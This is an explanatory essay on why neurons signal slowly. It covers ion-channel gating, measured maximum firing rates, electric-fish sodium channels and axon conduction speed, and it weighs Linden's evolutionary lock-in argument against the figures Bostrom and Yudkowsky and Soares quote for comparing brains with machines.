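# Why brains run on slow, noisy neurons: conduction speed, firing rates, noise and the evolutionary lock-in argument

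## How neurons signal, and the claim that evolution was stuck with them

The human brain computes with neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief pulses of voltage and small releases of chemicals. A person has somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them. Neurons are slow compared with electronics. Popular accounts put a neuron's top rate between a hundred and a thousand pulses a second, and the pulses travel at 120 metres a second or less. A computer chip goes through billions of cycles a second, and its signals move at a large fraction of the speed of light. The chemical step between neurons also often fails.

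One explanation for this gap is historical. Neurons work with salt water, fatty membranes and protein pores, and animals had this equipment some 600 million years before any of them could do arithmetic. Perhaps evolution could not replace this substrate, the physical parts in which a mind's computation takes place, so human thought is slower and noisier than physics requires. Phylogenetic lock-in is the claim that a lineage keeps an inherited part because no viable series of small changes leads to a better one. Whether lock-in explains the slowness of neurons is still disputed, and the answer depends on the details of how a neuron works.

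### One signal, from cell to cell

A neuron's signal depends on sodium and potassium being unevenly distributed across the cell's outer membrane. The membrane is a film of fat a few millionths of a millimetre thick, which charged atoms (ions) can hardly cross unaided. Protein pumps in the membrane use the cell's fuel to push out three sodium ions for every two potassium ions they bring in. This leaves sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside.

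The membrane also contains ion channels, protein pores that let particular ions through, many of which open or close in response to voltage. In a resting neuron, some potassium channels are open. Potassium leaks out through them, carrying positive charge with it, until the inside of the cell is negative enough to hold the remaining potassium back. The inside is then about 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside, a difference called the resting voltage. The pumps have already stored energy, as in a charged battery, so the cell can signal quickly just by opening channels.

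A neuron receives most of its input through branches called dendrites. Chemicals from other cells open channels there, and each opening slightly raises or lowers the voltage. These changes fade as they spread, and they add up at the start of the axon, the long thin fibre that carries the neuron's output. If the voltage there rises about 15 thousandths of a volt above rest, sodium channels begin to open. Sodium pours in and raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. In a fraction of a millisecond the inside of the cell swings from negative to positive. Then the sodium channels shut, more potassium channels open, and the outflow of potassium brings the voltage back down.

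This pulse is called the action potential, or spike, and in many neurons it lasts about a millisecond. It is followed by a short refractory period, when the neuron cannot fire again, or can do so only with difficulty, because its sodium channels have not yet reset. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

The spike travels down the axon by being renewed at each patch of membrane. Sodium entering at one patch raises the voltage of the next, which reaches its own threshold and fires. The zone of open channels moves along the fibre, though no ion travels the whole way, and because each patch renews the spike, it arrives as tall as it started. Each renewal takes time, because charge has to build up across the membrane and proteins have to change shape. These delays limit the spike's speed, called the conduction velocity. Many vertebrate axons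 are insulated by myelin, a coat of fatty membrane layers, and in these the spike needs renewing only at gaps in the coat, which makes it much faster. A copper wire carries an electrical signal as a field, without waiting for any molecule along the way.

The far end of the axon almost touches another neuron at a junction called a synapse. An arriving spike opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters causes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, to merge with the membrane and empty into the gap. The molecules drift across and open channels in the next cell, causing small voltage changes that again add up. Release is partly random, so a spike can arrive at a synapse without releasing any neurotransmitter.

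### The case against the neuron

David Linden, a professor of neuroscience at Johns Hopkins University, bases an argument about human nature on the poor quality of neurons. In *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition*, a lecture printed with pages from his 2007 book *The Accidental Mind*, Linden (2008) calls neurons "slow, leaky, unreliable" and complains of their "severely limited signaling range". He says that a neuron sends at most about a thousand impulses a second, leaks signals to its neighbours, and carries information at a millionth of the speed of electricity in copper wire. He adds that a spike reaching the end of an axon triggers the release of transmitter only about one time in three.

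The argument's historical claim is that neurons have kept essentially the same design since they appeared some 600 million years ago in animals resembling jellyfish. Linden says evolution never gets to "wipe the slate clean", and compares it to having to turn a Model T Ford into a Formula One car by adding parts and removing none. He described evolution to NPR (2010) as a tinkerer and a cheapskate that adapts old parts where it can instead of making new ones.

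He also illustrated the delay for NPR with a giant whose head is in Baltimore and whose toe is off South Africa. If a shark bit her toe on Monday, she would feel it on Wednesday and pull the toe away on Saturday. The two-day delay before she feels the bite is about right, since the signal would have to cover about 13,000 kilometres at about 75 metres a second, a reasonable speed for a fast nerve fibre. But the delay is that long only because the giant is so big. At the same speed, a signal would travel the length of an ordinary person in a little more than 20 milliseconds. Whether that is a serious handicap depends on what else in the body has to happen before the foot moves.

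Linden argues that the brain has to be large because neurons are poor processors, and clever behaviour requires a great many of them, densely connected. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each to get 500 trillion connections. Some 23,000 genes cannot specify that many, so experience has to finish the wiring. That requires a long childhood, which means parents need to stay together. He describes the final link, from inefficient neurons to marriage, as extreme speculation. The whole argument assumes that a brain with better processors would have needed fewer of them.

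Linden's most striking evidence for his history is an experiment that Larry Weiskrantz ran at Oxford in the 1970s with people blind from damage to the visual cortex. Asked to post a letter through a slot that might be upright or level, many of them turned the letter correctly far more often than chance would predict, while insisting that they were guessing. Linden explains that an older visual pathway in the midbrain was still working under the newer one, and he likens the brain to an ice-cream cone to which evolution keeps adding scoops. The comparison is rough, since lizards have forebrains too. The survival of old circuits beneath new ones is also no evidence that the cells in either had to go on using sodium channels and drifting molecules, so the claim that evolution was locked into those mechanisms needs its own support.

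*Brain Evolution*, a review of Linden's book in a journal of life-science education, praised his explanations but found his conclusion about flawed design unconvincing. It fairly objected that he cites little recent research for that conclusion and that too much about the brain is still unknown to support it. It also argued that engineers would hardly imitate the brain in robots if its design were so bad. This argument is weaker, because an engineer can copy how a brain organises its work and run the copy on entirely different parts.

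### The same numbers in arguments about machines

Two books on artificial intelligence use the slowness of neurons for another purpose, to show how far human thought could be surpassed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds could have. AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He gives neurons a peak speed of about 200 Hz, against roughly 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. He argues that anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen, so the brain has to do many things at once.

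Bostrom puts the speed of axons at 120 metres a second or less and derives a limit on brain size from it. If any two points in a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way and can travel at most 60 centimetres. A sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. A human brain, at well over a litre, occupies only about a hundredth of that volume, so this limit does not constrain it at the top speed Bostrom quotes. The permitted volume shrinks quickly for slower axons. An electronic system under the same rule could be as large as a dwarf planet. Bostrom adds that neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a brain must use several elements for a job that one reliable element could do.

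Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be lethal, put the maximum firing rate even lower. "Even the fastest biological neurons only fire a hundred times per second", they write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the book's online supplement. From this they derive a possible 10,000-fold advantage in thinking speed for machines. They say this illustrates what physics permits and is not a prediction about simulating a neuron in full.

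The quoted maximum firing rate is 1,000, 200 or 100 Hz, depending on the author, and measured maxima do vary widely with cell type. This tenfold spread hardly affects a comparison with gigahertz electronics, but it matters a good deal for the question of what evolution could do with ion channels. If some neurons fire faster than a quoted maximum, that maximum is not a limit of the ion channels themselves.

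### Four claims in one

Neither Bostrom's passage nor the page by Yudkowsky and Soares tells a story about why neurons are slow. Their conclusions about machines need only the premise that something faster can exist. Linden's argument needs a good deal more, and it comes apart into four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The parts are old: human neurons signal with essentially the machinery of early animals.
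2. Better parts are physically possible.
3. No viable path led from the old parts to the better ones.
4. Selection would have favoured the better parts if they had appeared.

Biologists can check how old the parts are by comparing channels, transmitters and the genes for them across distantly related animals. Finding that they are old would do little by itself to support Linden's argument, because old parts can be excellent. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the cell's fuel, is well over a billion years old and runs close to the thermodynamic limit.

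The claim about better parts depends on what they are better at and where they can be made. Transistors are faster than neurons, but they are made in factories, so they don't show that a cell could grow anything comparable. Being faster also doesn't mean they use less energy. *Brain Efficiency*, a long post about what the brain's efficiency implies for AI, treats energy as the open question. If the brain falls about a millionfold short of the practical limits, computer hardware can still improve a lot after it matches the brain. If the brain is already near those limits, most of that room for improvement is gone.

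The lock-in argument depends mainly on there being no viable evolutionary path from neurons to something better. Natural selection works through individuals that survive and breed, so every intermediate form has to function at least about as well as the one before it, and a lineage may sit at a local optimum where each small change makes it worse. Testing this argument requires distinguishing replacement from retuning, which changes the properties of an inherited part (its kinetics, size, number or insulation) but keeps its working principle. Myelin is a major example of retuning, because a myelinated axon still relays a spike from one set of sodium channels to the next. A long record of retuning is compatible with lock-in, but the more of the performance gap retuning could have closed, the less remains for lock-in to explain.

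Selection favors a faster neuron only if the benefits of speed to the animal outweigh the drawbacks, and Linden assumes that they do. An animal whose muscles take tens of milliseconds to contract may gain little from saving one millisecond in a nerve, but it may gain more if the saving repeats at every step of a long chain of processing.

If any of the last three claims is false, lock-in does not explain why neurons are slow. Neurons would still be just as slow, and the arguments about machines would be no stronger or weaker.

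### Two other explanations

A rival explanation is that living things never had better parts available. A cell has to build its signalling equipment from proteins, fats and salts, in water and at body temperature, and repair it while it is running. Chip makers use purified silicon and temperatures that no cell survives. Under the cell's conditions, ions crossing a membrane may be the best signalling method possible, and any lineage that evolved quick behaviour would arrive at something similar. Douglas Fox raises this possibility in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, asking whether neuron-based intelligence faces a hard physical limit, for humans and for "all of life as we know it". Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports a narrower version, that the human axon may already be at or close to its physical limit. The two versions need different evidence, and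 a limit on neurons counts against lock-in only if cells had no alternative to neurons, because a lineage can refine an inherited part to its limit and still be locked into it.

The other rival explanation accepts that evolution could have produced faster signalling, but holds that it would have used too much energy for the benefit. Every spike lets ions flow down their gradients, and pumps must then use energy to restore those gradients. The human brain already uses about 20 per cent of the calories a person eats, according to NPR. Sterling and Laughlin's *Neural Design* treats economy as the principle behind much of the brain's layout. On this account, higher firing rates and thicker axons use disproportionately more energy for each extra bit of information they carry, so a well-adapted brain sends only what the receiving cells need, at the lowest rate that works, and keeps its axons thin.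 If this is right, slow neurons save energy where speed matters less, and fast ones should appear wherever an animal's life depends on speed.

Evidence that neurons use resources efficiently bears mostly on whether evolution could retune them. It can show that a brain with sodium channels and axons runs them at a sensible speed for the resources they use, but not whether a different substrate would have been more efficient. A biologist could therefore fully accept that efficiency explains firing rates and still believe that evolution was locked into the substrate.

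## Ion channels as switches and the ceiling on firing rates

How fast a neuron can fire depends first on how quickly its ion channels can change shape and change back. The speed of these channels also gives a first estimate of how much evolution could improve neurons by adjusting the channels.

### How a channel opens and shuts

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how neurons produce spikes in 1952, before the modern idea of an ion channel existed. Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini (2023) recount their reasoning in *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*. Sodium and potassium currents depended strictly on the voltage across the membrane, so something charged inside the membrane had to move when the voltage changed. From the way the currents rose and fell, Hodgkin and Huxley inferred that three charged particles had to move before sodium could pass, and four before potassium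 could. This movement of charge is itself a very small current, which two laboratories first recorded in 1973. For the sodium channel, it was about 2 per cent of the largest sodium current.

The "particles" turned out to be parts of the channel protein. A sodium channel is a single chain of about 1,800 amino acids, folded into four similar domains that each cross the membrane six times. The fourth crossing in each domain is a helix called S4, which carries four to seven positive charges, one at every third position. In a resting neuron, the negative interior pulls these charges inward. When the voltage rises, the pull weakens and S4 twists as it slides outward, its positive charges pairing with one negative charge after another on the neighbouring helices.

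Richard Horn and his co-workers tested this picture by replacing the charged amino acids of one S4 helix, one at a time, with cysteine, which certain reagents react with. These reagents could reach some positions from inside the cell when the channel was at rest and from outside when it was active. Parts of the helix therefore cross from one side of the membrane to the other.

During a spike, the S4 helices of the first three domains move quickly and the pore opens, letting sodium in. The fourth S4 moves more slowly, and sodium is already flowing before this helix has visibly moved. Its movement accompanies inactivation, in which a loop between the third and fourth domains, on the inner side of the protein, stops the flow. Biologists have not fully settled how the loop does this.

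Potassium channels respond to the same rise in voltage, but in the squid axon their currents are roughly ten times slower than the sodium currents. This delay lets the voltage rise, because if potassium left as quickly as sodium entered, the two flows would largely cancel. Once the potassium current brings the voltage down, the S4 helices of the sodium channels return to their resting positions.

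Inactivation delays that return. Nearly all of a sodium channel's moving charge returns immediately after a voltage pulse shorter than about a millisecond, but only about a third does after a pulse of 10 milliseconds or more, and the rest returns only when the channel recovers. Channels that have not yet recovered are the main cause of the refractory period, so a cell that has to fire again quickly benefits from short spikes.

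### A steeper switch than a transistor

A formula from statistical physics describes how sharply a channel responds to voltage. For a channel with just two states, open and closed,

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ze(V − V½)/kT))

P(open) is the probability that the channel is open or, for a large number of channels, the fraction that are open. V is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, and V½ is the voltage at which half the channels are open. z is the number of elementary charges that cross the whole voltage difference when the channel opens, and e is the size of one such charge, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Boltzmann's constant k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature, about 310 kelvin in the human body. So ze(V − V½) is an electrical energy, while kT is the typical energy of random molecular collisions. A voltage change can flip the switch reliably only if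 it supplies an electrical energy several times kT.

When nearly all the channels are closed, the formula reduces to P(open) ≈ exp(ze(V − V½)/kT). Raising the open fraction tenfold then takes a voltage change of (kT/ze) × ln 10. At 37 °C, kT/e is 26.7 millivolts (mV) and ln 10 is 2.30, so a switch with one charge needs a little over 61 mV.

A similar limit applies to ordinary transistors. Chris Diorio, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, points out that transistors and nerve membranes both hold back charged particles with an energy barrier, and that the particles' energies have the same thermal distribution in both. Lowering the barrier therefore increases the flow exponentially. But each electron in a transistor crosses the barrier alone, carrying a single charge. However well a conventional transistor is made, when it is nearly off at room temperature, raising its current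 tenfold takes at least about 60 mV.

A channel avoids this limit because its charges belong to one protein and act together on one pore. With 12 charges, the voltage needed for a tenfold change falls to 61.5 mV/12, or about 5 mV.

The count of 12 is well supported, at least for some of the best-studied channels. *Voltage-sensing domains*, a review of the part of the protein that contains S4, gives 13 charges for the fruit fly's Shaker potassium channel, 12 for the sodium channel of muscle and 9 for one calcium channel. Catacuzzeno and colleagues describe how researchers obtained such figures. Some measured the total charge that moved in a patch of membrane and divided it by the number of channels there, which they counted with a radioactive toxin or estimated from electrical noise. Others measured how steeply the open fraction rose with voltage when almost every channel was closed. For the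 Shaker channel, these methods gave similar counts of 13.6, 12.9 and 12.6 charges. *Voltage-sensor movements in the Eag Kv channel under an applied electric field* quotes an estimate of only six for hERG, a human potassium channel, which would make the tenfold step about 10 mV.

The figure of 5 mV also holds only while few channels are open. A potassium channel has four sensors that must all move before it opens, but the simple formula treats opening as one event. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* therefore raises the right-hand side of the formula to the fourth power. With three charges on each sensor, the channel responds as steeply as a single switch with 12 charges at very negative voltages, where all four movements are unlikely. Near the middle of the curve, where most sensors have already moved, it responds about as steeply as a single switch with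 four charges. This is roughly consistent with measurements. In *A Non-canonical Voltage-Sensing Mechanism Controls Gating in K2P K+ Channels*, fitting the simple formula to the potassium channel Kv2.1 gave only 4.6 charges.

Even so, the protein is a much sharper switch. At the limiting slope, the 15 mV between rest and threshold would multiply the open fraction of a 12-charge channel by more than 800, but the current through a one-charge switch by only 1.75. This sensitivity lets neurons signal with voltage swings of about a tenth of a volt. Linden's complaint that neurons are made of poor parts does not hold for the voltage sensor, which responds more steeply to voltage than the standard electronic switch.

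### Where the time goes

How steeply a channel's open probability depends on voltage is separate from how fast the channel responds. The formula for P(open) gives the fraction of channels open at steady state, which takes time to reach.

In Hodgkin and Huxley's scheme, each sensor moves outward at a rate α and back at a rate β. After a sudden change in voltage, the proportion of sensors in the outward position approaches its new value exponentially, with a time constant of 1/(α + β). A sodium channel needs three sensors out at once, so the sodium flow follows the cube of this proportion and starts with a lag. After one time constant, the proportion has covered 63 per cent of the distance to its final value, but the flow has reached only 25 per cent of its final level.

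Voltage changes α and β, but the protein still has to move. A helix has to turn and slide, break its contacts with neighbouring charges and make new ones, and random collisions have to supply the energy for each step. Recordings since 1973 have shown that the sensors pass through several intermediate positions. A fast sodium channel takes tens of microseconds to switch. An electronic switch takes picoseconds (millionths of a millionth of a second), because its electrons move through a solid crystal that keeps its shape. The channel responds sharply to voltage because it moves many charges on one large molecule, but moving that molecule through a series of shapes takes far longer than moving an electron.

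The membrane adds an electrical delay because it stores charge like a capacitor and leaks it like a resistor. Its time constant, τ = RC, is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, and it equals the time the voltage takes to cover 63 per cent of the distance to a new steady level. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured it in fast-spiking neurons, which are inhibitory cells that can repeat brief spikes rapidly without slowing down. The time constants of the human cells averaged 10 milliseconds. Multiplying the cells' average resistance, 190 million ohms, by their average capacitance, 64 picofarads (million-millionths of a farad), gives about 12 milliseconds.

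A cell with a time constant of 10 milliseconds can still fire every two or three milliseconds, because it can reach threshold before its voltage settles. A current that would eventually raise the voltage by 158 mV raises it by 15 mV in the first millisecond. That current is more than ten times what would just reach threshold given unlimited time. Fast-spiking neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex have a time constant of 5.4 milliseconds, so a current that would eventually raise their voltage by 89 mV is enough to produce the same 15 mV rise in one millisecond.

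The time constant shrinks during the spike because open channels lower the resistance. A hundredfold drop in resistance would cut a time constant of 10 milliseconds to 0.1 milliseconds. A cell can also keep its resistance low between spikes by leaving more channels open, though its pumps then use more energy.

### One cycle per spike

A neuron that fires f times a second has 1/f seconds for each complete cycle. At 1,000 Hz that is one millisecond, which has to cover charging the membrane to threshold, the spike itself and the recovery of enough channels for another. The highest possible rate is therefore

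f(max) = 1 / (charging time + spike duration + recovery time)

If the spike and recovery together take one millisecond and the input is strong enough to make the charging time negligible, the ceiling is 1,000 Hz. Linden's figure of about a thousand impulses a second fits this calculation. Each time in the formula can vary, because it depends on which channels a cell makes, how many it makes and where it puts them.

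Fast-spiking neurons show the effect of changing one type of ion channel. They contain potassium channels from the Kv3 family, which open and close unusually quickly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found these channels both necessary and sufficient for fast spiking. The quicker the potassium channels bring the voltage down, the shorter the spike and the sooner the sodium channels can reset.

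In the human cells that Wang and colleagues recorded, spike width also predicted the maximum firing rate better than the membrane time constant did. The maximum instantaneous rate was 175 Hz higher for each 0.1 ms decrease in spike width. Its correlation with spike width was −0.78, compared with only −0.27 for the membrane time constant. So channel speed seems to limit the maximum rate in these cells more than the resting properties of the membrane do.

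### How fast real neurons fire

Wang and colleagues measured the ceiling directly in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, 22 with epilepsy and 2 with tumours but no epilepsy. They kept the slices at 35 to 36 °C and passed half-second pulses of current into single neurons through a glass pipette, raising the current step by step until the spikes shrank below 30 mV. Across the 92 human neurons, the highest mean rate over a pulse averaged 338 Hz, and the highest instantaneous rate, which is one divided by the shortest gap between two spikes, averaged 453 Hz. In monkey neurons, the averages were 450 and 611 Hz.

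The team also recorded from awake animals with electrodes outside the cells, and identified probable fast-spiking neurons by their narrow spikes. The table lists the average maximum for each group of cells.

| Fast-spiking neurons recorded by Wang and colleagues | Preparation | Maximum mean rate | Maximum instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, mostly temporal cortex (92 cells) | Slices, injected current | 338 Hz | 453 Hz |
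| Monkey, frontal and temporal cortex (23) | Slices, injected current | 450 Hz | 611 Hz |
| Mouse, entorhinal cortex (41) | Slices, injected current | 215 Hz | 342 Hz |
| Mouse, primary visual cortex (45) | Slices, injected current | 415 Hz | 582 Hz |
| Monkey, parietal cortex (18) | Awake, holding its gaze still | not given | 746 Hz |
| Mouse, primary visual cortex (18) | Awake, watching moving gratings | not given | 562 Hz |

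Individual cells varied a good deal around these averages. The fastest human neuron had a mean rate of 641 Hz and an instantaneous rate of 856 Hz. One unit in the awake monkey reached 1,717 Hz, but that figure needs some caution because it rests on the single shortest gap between two spikes, and spikes from two neighbouring neurons can sometimes be mistaken for one neuron's when the electrode is outside the cells. The shortest 1 per cent of gaps, which corresponded to rates above about 540 Hz, are a better guide to how fast the monkey's neurons fired.

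The human tissue came from patients, while the monkeys were healthy, so these results don't establish that monkeys have faster cortical cells than people. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between cells from epileptic and non-epileptic patients, but only 13 cells came from non-epileptic patients, and the team does not rule out an effect of disease.

The comparison within the mouse is more informative. Cells in its visual cortex had a mean maximum firing rate nearly twice that of cells in its entorhinal cortex, although both groups have the same genome and come from the same population of precursor cells. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference must come mostly from how the cells mature after birth and from the activity they experience. If development alone can nearly double the maximum rate, the lower maximum in the entorhinal cortex cannot be the limit set by mouse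 ion channels.

Still faster cells are found in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its input arrives along axons called mossy fibres, which end in unusually large terminals. Delvendahl and Hallermann (2016), in *The cerebellar mossy fiber synapse as a model for high-frequency transmission*, report that these fibres reach instantaneous rates of about 1,000 Hz in living animals during responses to touch, and average about 350 Hz over a short burst. In brain slices, experimenters could trigger spikes reliably at up to 1,600 Hz, which leaves 0.625 milliseconds for each cycle. Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrafast Action Potentials Mediate Kilohertz Signaling at a Central Synapse*, had recorded bursts of up to 1,500 Hz directly from the terminals. The spikes there last about a tenth of a millisecond at half their height. The sodium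 current behind each spike lasts 73 microseconds and the potassium current 61, so the tenfold lag of potassium in the squid axon is not a fixed property of such channels.

Granule cells, which receive this input, can also fire very fast. In *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*, van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013) recorded bursts of tens of spikes at more than 800 Hz in awake rabbits and mice. Delvendahl and Hallermann list other fast-firing cells: auditory brainstem neurons that reach about 1,000 Hz, cortical "chattering" cells that reach about 800 Hz within a burst, and spider touch receptors that fire at 600 Hz.

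A fast train of spikes is only useful if the synapse can pass it on. In *Bassoon Speeds Vesicle Reloading at a Central Excitatory Synapse* (2010), Hallermann, Fejtova and colleagues stimulated single mossy fibres in mouse brain slices 300 times a second and measured the current in a granule cell. Within 20 spikes, the brief current after each spike had fallen to about 15 per cent of its initial size. A shortage of transmitter explains much of the fall. Each connection had about seven release sites, and each site could reload about 70 times a second, so the connection could supply about 500 packets of transmitter a second. That is fewer than two per spike, whereas a single spike after a rest released five or six. The receiving cell's response to each packet also fell to about 65 per cent of its initial size.

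The same experiments included mice without Bassoon, a very large protein at the release site that appears to have originated in vertebrates. In these mice, reloading ran at less than half the normal rate and the current fell to about 9 per cent. Vertebrates had therefore added a component that let an old kind of synapse carry faster signals.

Most neurons usually fire far below these maximum rates. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, average a few spikes a second, though some reach 300 Hz within a burst. Granule cells at rest fire about once every two seconds. Delvendahl and Hallermann argue that high rates still have an evolutionary advantage, because one neuron firing at 20 Hz delivers as many spikes as four at 5 Hz and takes up less space. This resembles Linden's assumption that better processors would allow a smaller brain. But Delvendahl and Hallermann accept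 that the cortex may benefit from having many slow cells, since its connections are weak and its signalling is less robust. If so, low average rates there are part of how the circuit works and don't show that its channels are at their limit.

### The electric fish that fires all its life

The fastest sustained firing known comes from *Apteronotus* and its relatives, a family of South American fish that navigate and communicate with weak electric fields. Depending on the species, their electric organs discharge between 650 and 1,800 times a second, continuously throughout the fish's life. Most electric fish build this organ from muscle. Fish of this family lose the muscle organ early in life and replace it with the enlarged axons of spinal neurons, so the discharge rate is the firing rate of neurons. The upper end of their range exceeds the mossy fibre's 1,600 Hz, which Delvendahl and Hallermann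 believed was the highest rate reported in a neuron, and the fish doesn't have to stop after a burst.

Thompson, Infield and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid evolution of a voltage-gated sodium channel gene*, traced part of this ability to one gene. Earlier work had shown that the spinal neurons have a persistent sodium current, which flows because some sodium channels fail to inactivate completely. This current pushes the cell towards its next spike without input from other neurons. To find its source, Thompson and colleagues checked which sodium channel genes were active in the muscle and spinal cord of several species.

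They found that a sodium channel gene normally active in muscle had duplicated in the branch of the family that includes *Apteronotus*. One copy stayed in muscle. The other also became active in the spinal cord, where it supplied 21 to 45 per cent of the sodium channel messenger RNA. No one had previously seen a muscle-type sodium channel gene active in any vertebrate's spinal cord.

The new copy changed quickly. Thompson and colleagues date the duplication to about 14.5 million years ago, and most of the resulting changes in the protein to before 12.4 million years ago. The gap is about 2 million years, but the error range on each date spans about 18 million. The mutations are better evidence of selection than the dates. Just after the duplication, mutations that altered the protein accumulated 1.58 times as fast as silent ones, after adjusting for the number of sites where each could occur,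 compared with 0.09 times as fast in the rest of the family tree. A ratio above one suggests that selection was favouring change.

The changes clustered in the parts of the channel that cause inactivation. Five were at the site where the inactivating loop is thought to dock, in a stretch that had otherwise barely changed in vertebrate sodium channels for about 550 million years. Three more were on the loop itself, and two of those occurred before the duplication.

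Thompson and colleagues tested these changes by building them into Nav1.5, a sodium channel from the human heart, and producing the altered channels in frog eggs. Neither the ordinary channel nor the one with only the loop changes had a visible persistent current. The five changes at the docking site produced a large one, and adding the loop changes reduced it to at most about 6 per cent of the peak current. The older loop mutations, harmless by themselves, may have made the later docking-site mutations tolerable.

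The altered channel also suited the neurons it came from. Its persistent current began at about −60 mV, and the fish's neurons fall only to between −40 and −50 mV after each spike, so some current would flow throughout the cycle. The channel also recovered from inactivation faster than the ordinary one, but only in the first fraction of a millisecond.

This is strong evidence that the mutations cause a persistent current, but weaker evidence that they explain the fish's speed. Thompson and colleagues tested them in a human heart channel, not in a fish neuron, and the neurons contain other sodium and potassium channels that may have changed too. Some relatives outside the branch with the duplicated gene also exceed 1,000 Hz, so the gene may matter more for firing without a prompt than for reaching that rate. The gene also remains active in the fish's muscles, and nobody knows how the fish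 avoids the problems that a persistent current causes in people with certain muscle diseases.

Even with those doubts, the fish weakens the version of the lock-in argument that treats long-unchanged parts as impossible to change. Part of the channel had hardly changed in 550 million years, but duplication made change possible because one copy could keep serving the muscle while the other changed. Evolution retuned the channel, but the fish's cells still fire by letting sodium through a protein pore, so the example leaves open whether evolution could have replaced the pore with something else.

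### The figures of 100 and 200 Hz

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 100 Hz and Bostrom's peak of 200 Hz are both too low as absolute ceilings on firing rates. The 100 Hz figure is too low by a factor of more than ten, and even the average fast-spiking cell in human cortex can sustain more than 300 Hz for half a second. Both figures would be generous estimates of a typical cortical neuron's second-to-second firing rate, but none of the three writers presents them that way.

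The correction barely changes the comparison with machines. Bostrom's processor is 10 million times faster than his 200 Hz neuron, and still about 1.1 million times faster than the fastest electric fish neurons, which fire at 1,800 Hz. A clock cycle and a spike do different amounts of work, so neither ratio measures how much faster a computer thinks. The correction is useful for the lock-in argument, though, because retuning has produced neurons nine times faster than Bostrom's supposed maximum, which closes just under one of the seven orders of magnitude in his comparison.

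## Travel time along axons and across synapses

A neuron may fire hundreds of times a second and still be slow to affect its neighbours, because each spike has to travel down an axon, then cross a synapse. These two steps account for much of a brain's latency, the time between an input and the resulting output. Axons differ in speed far more than neurons differ in maximum firing rate. The fastest known axon, in a shrimp, carries spikes about 600 times faster than a thin axon without myelin.

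### How a spike moves forward

A spike advances because each patch of membrane triggers the next through an electric current. Sodium ions entering at one patch repel the positive ions already inside, which repel those farther along. A current therefore flows along the axon's interior almost at once, and part of it charges the membrane just ahead.

Hartline and Colman (2007), in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, single out axial resistance and membrane capacitance as the two properties that control conduction speed. Axial resistance opposes current flowing along the axon's interior, and capacitance is the amount of charge needed to change the membrane's voltage by a given amount. The smaller their product, the sooner the membrane ahead reaches threshold. Its ion channels then take tens of microseconds to open.

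*Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction* ties a spike's speed to how quickly the membrane charges. Contrary to a popular explanation, the speed is not limited by how fast sodium diffuses into the cell. The membrane is only about 5 nanometres thick, and a sodium ion in water diffuses that far in about 10 billionths of a second. Sodium does not have to diffuse along the axon either. Diffusing a distance x takes roughly x²/2D, where D is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for sodium, so a millimetre would take more than six minutes, while a thin bare axon carries a spike that far in about three milliseconds.

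Myelin is further evidence against the diffusion account, because it can make an axon conduct ten times faster even though sodium still enters through the same kind of channel. The account is partly right, since ions in water carry current badly. The fluid inside an axon conducts electricity about 60 million times less well than copper, which is why axial resistance matters so much.

### Why thickness alone is an expensive way to gain speed

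A thicker axon has less axial resistance but more membrane to charge. For an axon of diameter d, the resistance per millimetre is proportional to 1/d², because the cross-sectional area grows with the square of the diameter. The capacitance per millimetre is proportional to d, because the circumference grows with the diameter. Their product therefore falls only as 1/d.

A longer stretch of axon has both more resistance and more capacitance, so the time it takes to charge is proportional to that product multiplied by the square of its length, L. In a given time, the current can therefore charge a stretch for which L² is proportional to d. Since the channels' opening time does not depend on the axon's thickness, the speed v grows in the same way as L:

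v ∝ √d (without myelin)

To carry spikes ten times faster, a bare axon has to be 100 times wider, and its cross-section has to be 10,000 times larger.

*Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* fits this law to a model axon 0.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, and the fitted constant gives a speed of 0.42 metres a second. *Recording Saltatory Conduction Along Sensory Axons Using a High-Density Microelectrode Array* reports a similar average speed, 0.35 metres a second, for real thin sensory axons grown in culture. The bare local axons of the cortex are about as thin, so they probably conduct at about the same speed.

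The squid's giant axon, which triggers its escape by jet propulsion, shows how much speed thickness alone can provide. *Penaeid shrimp genome provides insights into benthic adaptation and frequent molting* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives the axon's conduction speed as 20 metres a second. The axon can be about half a millimetre thick, and the constant from the simulation predicts about 10 metres a second at that size, which is a fair match for an extrapolation across a 600-fold range of diameters.

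The square-root law is less certain for the thinnest axons. *Axonal Velocity Distributions in Neural Field Equations* describes the measurements as inconclusive, with different results for squid, crabs and mammals. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that speed rises in direct proportion to diameter in very fine bare axons of vertebrates. If so, making those axons ten times faster would take 100 times the cross-sectional area, which is still a lot of space in a crowded brain.

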